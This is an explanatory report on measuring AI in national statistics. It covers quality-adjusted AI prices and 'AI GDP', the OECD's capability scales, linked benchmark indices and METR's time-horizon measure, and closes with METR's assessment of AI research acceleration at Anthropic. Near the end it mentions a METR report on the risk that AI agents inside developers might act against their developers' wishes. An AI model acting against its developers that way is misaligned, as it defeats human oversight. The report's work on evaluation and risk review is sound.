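Until 1985 the US accounts assumed that computer prices never changed, so a $1,000 computer counted as the same amount of output whether it was slow or fast. BEA then adopted an index, developed with IBM, that used hedonic regression. This technique estimates how much buyers pay for characteristics such as speed and memory. BEA could then calculate what a computer of fixed quality would cost each year.

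Suppose a basic computer costs $1,000 in the first year and one twice as fast costs $1,500. In the second year the faster one costs $1,000. People still pay $1,000 for a computer, but the like-for-like price has fallen by a third, from $1,500 to $1,000, so the same spending now buys 50% more volume. Volume doesn't double with speed because buyers had valued double the speed at only 50% more money.

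Countries adopted such methods at different times, and those that did not use them in the 1990s recorded much smaller falls in computer prices. Like the differing software estimates, this made growth comparisons between countries less reliable.

If spending on AI rises 2.4-fold and the price of a fixed level of performance falls by 90%, the price index falls from 1 to 0.1, and volume rises to 2.4 ÷ 0.1, or 24 times its original level. A small change in the estimated price fall would change this volume estimate substantially.

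| Fall in price of fixed performance | Rise in volume when spending rises 2.4-fold |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold |
| 50% | 4.8-fold |
| 80% | 12-fold |
| 90% | 24-fold |
| 95% | 48-fold |

An office that couldn't tell whether prices had fallen by 80% or 95% might publish any growth rate from 1,100% to 4,700%.

Statisticians could compare computers by speed and memory, but it is less clear what they should compare for AI. In the SNA consultation, Australia asked what the unit of quantity for AI would be, and the final guidance note doesn't specify one. The note recommends treating an AI service that improves with experience as having become cheaper, which requires a measure of improvement. Capability tests that remain comparable over time could provide one.

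Prices can also move in opposite directions at different stages of production. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that data-centre demand had pushed up memory chip prices. A statistical office that deflated server spending using a falling price for AI services would greatly overstate real investment.

### "AI GDP"

*AI在GDP统计中的位置在哪里* (2026), a brief from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, presents an ambitious attempt to apply quality adjustment to AI. It draws on a working paper by the economists Korinek and McKelvey, who estimate that in each of 2024 and 2025 spending on AI compute grew by more than 140%, raw computing capacity by more than 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000%. They also treat AI as a sector with its own GDP, which they estimate was roughly $250 billion in 2025, about the size of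 the American passenger airline industry, and growing at about 2,600% a year.

The $250 billion is a fairly ordinary estimate and comparable with other dollar figures, but the growth rate depends on the quality adjustment. Spending rose about 2.4-fold, computing capacity threefold and adjusted output 21-fold. So a given amount of computing capacity became only about 20% cheaper, while the output attributed to it rose sevenfold. Most of the growth in adjusted output comes from the estimated improvement in what AI systems do with their chips.

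The main objection is that performance per dollar on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) is not the same as value to users. A model may get much better at difficult mathematics while most customers ask it to write emails. Two models with the same score can also differ in how often they fail at ordinary tasks. Much of the spending goes on the newest models, whereas prices have fallen most for performance that was new a year or two ago.

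Buyers' choices can give some idea of how much a better model is worth. Suppose a task cost $10 last year with the best model. This year the same performance costs $1, but a customer pays $10 for a better model. If the customer knows both options, the improvement must be worth at least $9 to them. Last year, when the old model cost $10, they would have paid at least $19 for the new one. Its price has therefore fallen by at least 47%, from $19 to $10. If spending rose 2.4-fold, volume rose at least 4.6-fold, which is far below 24-fold but far above the growth in spending. The objection therefore weakens the 2,000% figure but doesn't justify a return to unadjusted spending. Customers who stay with a familiar model out of habit would make even the 4.6-fold figure too high.

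Adding such growth to the rest of the economy gives odd results. In a hypothetical example, AI GDP rises 2.4-fold in dollars to $250 billion, or from about 0.35% to 0.8% of US GDP, its volume rises 27-fold, and all of it goes to final users.

| Prices used to value AI output in both years | Addition to GDP growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The earlier year's | about 9 points |
| The later year's | about 0.8 points |
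| Average of the two methods | about 5 points |

European countries generally use the first method and the United States the third, so the same AI boom would add almost twice as much to measured growth in Europe as in the United States. Measured US growth in 2025 was about 2%. Computers caused a milder version of this problem, because valuing them at the high prices of an earlier base year exaggerated growth. In 1996 BEA began updating the prices every year, but annual updating doesn't help much when prices fall by 90% within the year.

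Much AI output is an input to other firms' production, so overstating the improvement in AI would have less effect on total GDP, but it would distort the figures for industries and make those that use AI look inefficient. If a statistical office records an insurer as using 24 times as much AI to send the same number of letters, the insurer's measured productivity falls and the AI company's rises.

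The brief treats the gap between AI GDP and ordinary GDP as informative in itself. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. One explanation is that the gains take time to appear. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology, in which performance improves and costs fall first, wide adoption and investment follow, and measurable productivity gains come last. The other explanation is that benchmark scores have risen much faster than the value of AI to its users, which would look much the same in current data.

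A statistical office could publish AI spending as the main figure and several volume estimates beside it, each with its price index, so that it would not have to choose between them. To build the price indices, it would need the prices and sales of old and new models sold at the same time, because these show what customers will pay for better performance. AI companies have these data and could supply them under an agreement like those for supermarket scanner data.

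## Measuring what AI can do: the OECD's capability scales and linked tests

National accountants who want to adjust AI prices for quality need a measure of AI capability that stays comparable from year to year. A single test rarely lasts long enough, because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, the main official attempt at a more durable measure, compare AI with human abilities. Researchers outside government have either put many tests on one statistical scale or measured the length of the tasks a model can complete.

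### Nine scales with five levels

The OECD released a trial version of its AI capability indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI matches every aspect of the corresponding human ability. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI blog, describes the long-term aim as "a PISA for AI". PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

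The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. The table shows these ratings alongside the main limitations listed in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Scale | Level | Main limitation in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too unreliable for level 3 |
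| Creativity | 3 | Language models stayed close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needed controlled, fairly tidy surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps |

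A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Ideally, people and AI systems would have taken the same tests, but the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that many abilities, such as creativity and social interaction, have no formal tests. The experts therefore also used competitions and studies of individual systems, and relied on their own judgement for the rest. The OECD's technical report contains a tenth draft scale, for consciousness, which the trial version leaves out.

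The scale for knowledge, learning and memory shows how the levels build on one another. The OECD's example of level 1 is Google Search retrieving information. By level 3, a system has learned what information means and can apply it to new situations, but it can't learn in real time. At level 4, it learns gradually through interaction with the world and recognises gaps in its own knowledge. At level 5, it no longer hallucinates (presents invented information as fact).

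The rule for awarding a level is less clear. One chapter of the OECD report requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, while the next requires "all aspects". The experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 on the language scale, and the models received level 3 because they had most of the aspects of that level. They would have received level 2 under a strict reading of the second rule.

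### The ratings two years later

The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project page listed no revised ratings in mid-2026, and the OECD does not appear to have published any since. The current ratings therefore predate OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, two early "reasoning" models.

Some of the 2024 descriptions are now wrong. The experts put language models at level 1 for problem solving and described them as unable to produce work substantially different from existing human knowledge. By late 2026, the best models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes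 how Anthropic's model Claude then settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The level the best models would get today is less clear. The scales require consistent and reliable performance, so a model that can prove a new theorem but still invents references might not get full credit. Success in mathematics is also poor evidence about robots, whose ratings need a separate review.

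Even if the OECD had updated the ratings promptly, they might have changed little, because each rating reflects the best system of any kind. Creativity was already rated at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while typical language models were at level 2. The level 2 rating for problem solving was based on symbolic systems, in which people write the rules by hand. Language models could have risen by a level on both scales without changing either published figure. The OECD could avoid this by publishing a separate rating for each type of system.

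Old ratings also affect other statistics. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper, compares AI's nine ratings with what each occupation requires, and treats a smaller gap as a sign that AI could affect the occupation more. Suppose a job needs level 4 problem solving, and AI was rated at level 2 in November 2024 but has since reached level 3. An analysis that used the old rating would show a gap of two levels instead of one, making the job look less exposed than it is.

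### Whether human abilities make a lasting yardstick

The OECD's main argument for its approach is that human abilities are "relatively fixed over time", so the scales will stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. Similarly, the Frascati Manual's definition of R&D has lasted because it names no technology.

But only the top of each scale is fixed this way. The experts arranged the lower levels by how hard each step is for AI, putting what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained at the top. The OECD acknowledges that this indirectly explains why all nine ratings are 2 or 3. The step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4, so a rating of 3 doesn't mean that AI is halfway to human ability.

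AI may also advance in a different order than the experts expected. Hallucination disappears at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. If developers eliminated hallucination in a system that could not yet learn from experience, that system would meet part of level 5 without having reached level 4. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales on this point. This would create a break in series, although the OECD could re-rate older systems if it kept the evidence on them.

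The scales also use more than one standard of human performance. Some compare AI with average people and others with experts. AI may also do things that no human can, and the OECD might add these abilities to later versions.

Disagreement among experts makes small changes in the ratings hard to interpret. The OECD warns that many researchers may not agree with its ratings, but it publishes only one level for each scale. Suppose the majority view sets the rating, and 16 of 30 experts favour level 3 while 14 favour level 2. If two of the 16 later switched to level 2, the rating would fall even though AI had not got worse. Publishing the distribution of opinions would show how little opinion had shifted.

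The first ratings were about seven months old when the OECD published them. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review backed by 30 countries, has had the same difficulty. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that the report began issuing updates between editions because a year was too long to wait. The OECD planned monthly expert surveys from 2026 and work on new tests from 2027. The surveys would be faster than a full review but would still measure expert opinion.

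### Linking an old test to a new one

Statisticians can also extend a measure beyond the life of any single test by using models that have taken more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 38 tests. The lead authors work at Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the work and supplied two of the authors. Their method resembles item response theory, a standard technique in educational testing. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the test's difficulty:

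Score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is higher for tests whose questions are closer in difficulty.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The model's capability is then 2 units above the old test's difficulty, since σ(2) is about 88%, and equal to the new test's difficulty, so the new test is 2 units harder. If a later model scores 73% on the new test, its capability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty and 3 units above the old test's. Statisticians can therefore estimate, without running the old test, that the later model would score about 95% on it.

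| Model | Capability | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Later | 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Hypothetical future model | 5 | 99% | 95% |

The table also shows why tests become less useful as AI improves. The improvement from 3 to 5 units adds 22 percentage points on the new test but only 4 on the old one. If a few per cent of the old test's official answers were wrong, that 4-point gain could disappear.

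The method resembles splicing two series across a break, with the models scored on more than one test providing the overlap. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had taken every test.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI uses the same approach in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

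### What the link assumes

The formula gives each model a single capability score, but models have different strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on the programming test. If the index contains many programming tests and developers put more effort into programming, the index will rise faster than capability in general. The OECD's nine scales avoid this problem by keeping abilities separate.

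The link also needs enough models that have taken both tests. In the example it depends on one model, so any error in that model's scores affects every later comparison. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models with results from three or fewer tests. The difficulty of the newest tests is the hardest to estimate, because few models have done well on them, and the researchers think they probably overestimated it.

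Leaked answers can distort the scale for years. Suppose the first model's training data contained some of the old test's answers, which raised its score from 88% to 95%. The new test would then appear to be 3 units harder than the old one instead of 2. The later model's capability would be estimated at 4 instead of 3, even if that model had never seen a leaked answer. Keeping some questions secret and using several shared models would reduce the risk.

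Wrong slopes have a similar effect. If the old test's slope were actually 2, a score of 88% would put the first model only 1 unit above the test's difficulty, and the new test would be 1 unit harder than the old one instead of 2.

An official index of this kind would also need a policy on revisions. Because the method estimates everything together, adding a new test can change the scores of models released years earlier. A statistical office could publish a frozen series for users who need stable figures and a revised one for users who want the best current estimate, as long as it labelled them clearly. The index would also need rules for weighting tests, because splitting one test into two similar halves currently roughly doubles its influence.

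Finally, linking tests into an index makes comparisons over time easier, but doesn't make the tests more like real work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the time a person needs for a task, which most people will understand more easily than a score of 2.65. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then have a model attempt them. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

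A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model may need only a few minutes. METR estimated that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024.

The choice of success rate greatly affects METR's time-horizon estimates. The table gives these estimates, in minutes, for two models from the winter of 2025–26.

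| Success rate | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 719 |
| 80% | 55 | 70 |

Claude's time horizon was 82% longer than GPT-5.2's at a 50% success rate, but only 27% longer at 80%. An employer who can easily check the result may care more about the comparison at 50%, but even an 80% success rate is too low if mistakes are expensive.

The result also depends on whose time METR measures. If a software repair takes the program's regular maintainer one hour and a newcomer four, a model that completes it could be credited with either a one-hour or a four-hour task. As models improve, researchers also need longer tasks, which cost more to time and are harder to score automatically.

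Time horizons and linked scores agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their fitted curve, GPT-4's score corresponds to a task of about four minutes and GPT-5's to one of about three hours. But both measures favour work with clear right answers, so both could miss weaknesses in other work.

An official publication could use the linked index as its long series and use time horizons to explain that series. The OECD's scales would still be useful for abilities that few tests cover, such as manipulating objects and social interaction.

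### Which model, with which tools and budget

A capability figure also depends on which models it covers. Released models suit price statistics because customers can buy them and outsiders can test them. Governments concerned about safety also need to know about the stronger models that developers use internally. Mixing the two in one series would create a break whenever a developer changed its release policy. If a company kept its best model private for six months, an index of released models would stay flat and then jump, although the capability already existed. Separate, clearly labelled series for released and internal models would show what had happened.

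Scores can also change with test conditions, such as the instructions a model receives, the software around it and the amount of computing it may use. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With five independent attempts and an automatic checker that always picked out a correct answer, it would solve about 99% of tasks. Both figures would be accurate, but comparing one model's first-attempt score with another's best-of-five score would not be valid.

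If a statistical office fixed the budget at, say, $10 per task, the series would reflect both better models and lower prices, because $10 buys more computing each year. That might suit an employer who wants to know what AI can do for $10, but a price index already accounts for falling prices, so using this series in one would count them twice. Fixing the number of attempts and the software instead would separate the two effects, but that set-up would eventually become unrealistic.

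The best solution is probably to test each new model with both a standard set-up and the best one available. When the office replaces the standard set-up, it should run some older models on the new one to create an overlap. Developers withdraw old models from sale, so the office would need agreements with them to keep those models available for testing.

### Whether capability belongs to a country

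The OECD's nine scales rate the best AI in the world and have no national figures. *The OECD.AI Index (technical paper)* (2026) describes a separate OECD index, from February 2026, that combines indicators on countries' AI ecosystems and policies to cover what it calls "national AI capabilities". A country can do well on such an index without having developed a leading model, so using the word "capability" for both kinds of figure could confuse readers.

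A national figure for AI capability could refer to the best model a country's companies have developed, or to the best one its residents can use. A country without AI developers would have no result on the first measure, but could match the United States on the second if the same models were on sale there. The first is relevant to industrial policy and security, and the second to productivity.

Language is one reason for national testing. A model that drafts contracts well in English may do much worse in Estonian, and Estonia's statistical office has more reason to measure this than an American developer does. The office could translate a set of questions and test the models available in the country. For most other abilities, national tests would duplicate work, and an international programme would cost less and produce results that are easier to compare.

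### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can test released models, but they need a developer's permission to study internal ones. In November 2026 METR published an unusually detailed study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing to the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

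METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

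The estimate relies partly on linked tests, through Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models less closely to the tests than its competitors did.

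The baseline also affects the result. Ho and colleagues found that progress among the best models had already nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, so METR was comparing recent progress with an already fast period. In simulated data, their method usually detected a sudden doubling in speed within two or three months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. They recommend combining the method with other evidence, as METR did.

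Most of that other evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that important evidence was missing, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

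That explanation is plausible, because describing how a laboratory speeds up its research could help its competitors. But readers can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another team could have reached a different estimate from the same material. This matters most for METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which public test scores can't confirm. Commentators have nevertheless based strong predictions on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that by naive extrapolation, AI would fully drive its own improvement in less than a year.

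The access still produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR read, in which the company thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was correct for that indicator, but did not show readers how close it was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

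METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it found that a staff survey on the use of AI models was too small and that its questions were not detailed enough. An outside reviewer can find such weaknesses even when it can't publish all its evidence.

Secrecy sometimes removes less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from omissions the report noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is probably more valuable to competitors than evidence about its safeguards.

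Statistical offices also publish conclusions from data that nobody else may see, but the law sets their confidentiality rules in advance and applies them to every respondent, whereas Anthropic could decide what to remove from METR's text. An official evaluator could agree beforehand with all developers on a short list of results it would always publish, such as the index score, the tests, the budget and whether the model was on sale. A second team could repeat the analysis of the confidential evidence in a secure room.

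METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so covering five developers twice a year would take about 280 person-weeks, which is the work of only about six full-time staff. Regular access would be harder to secure, because under a voluntary arrangement a developer could refuse the next assessment.
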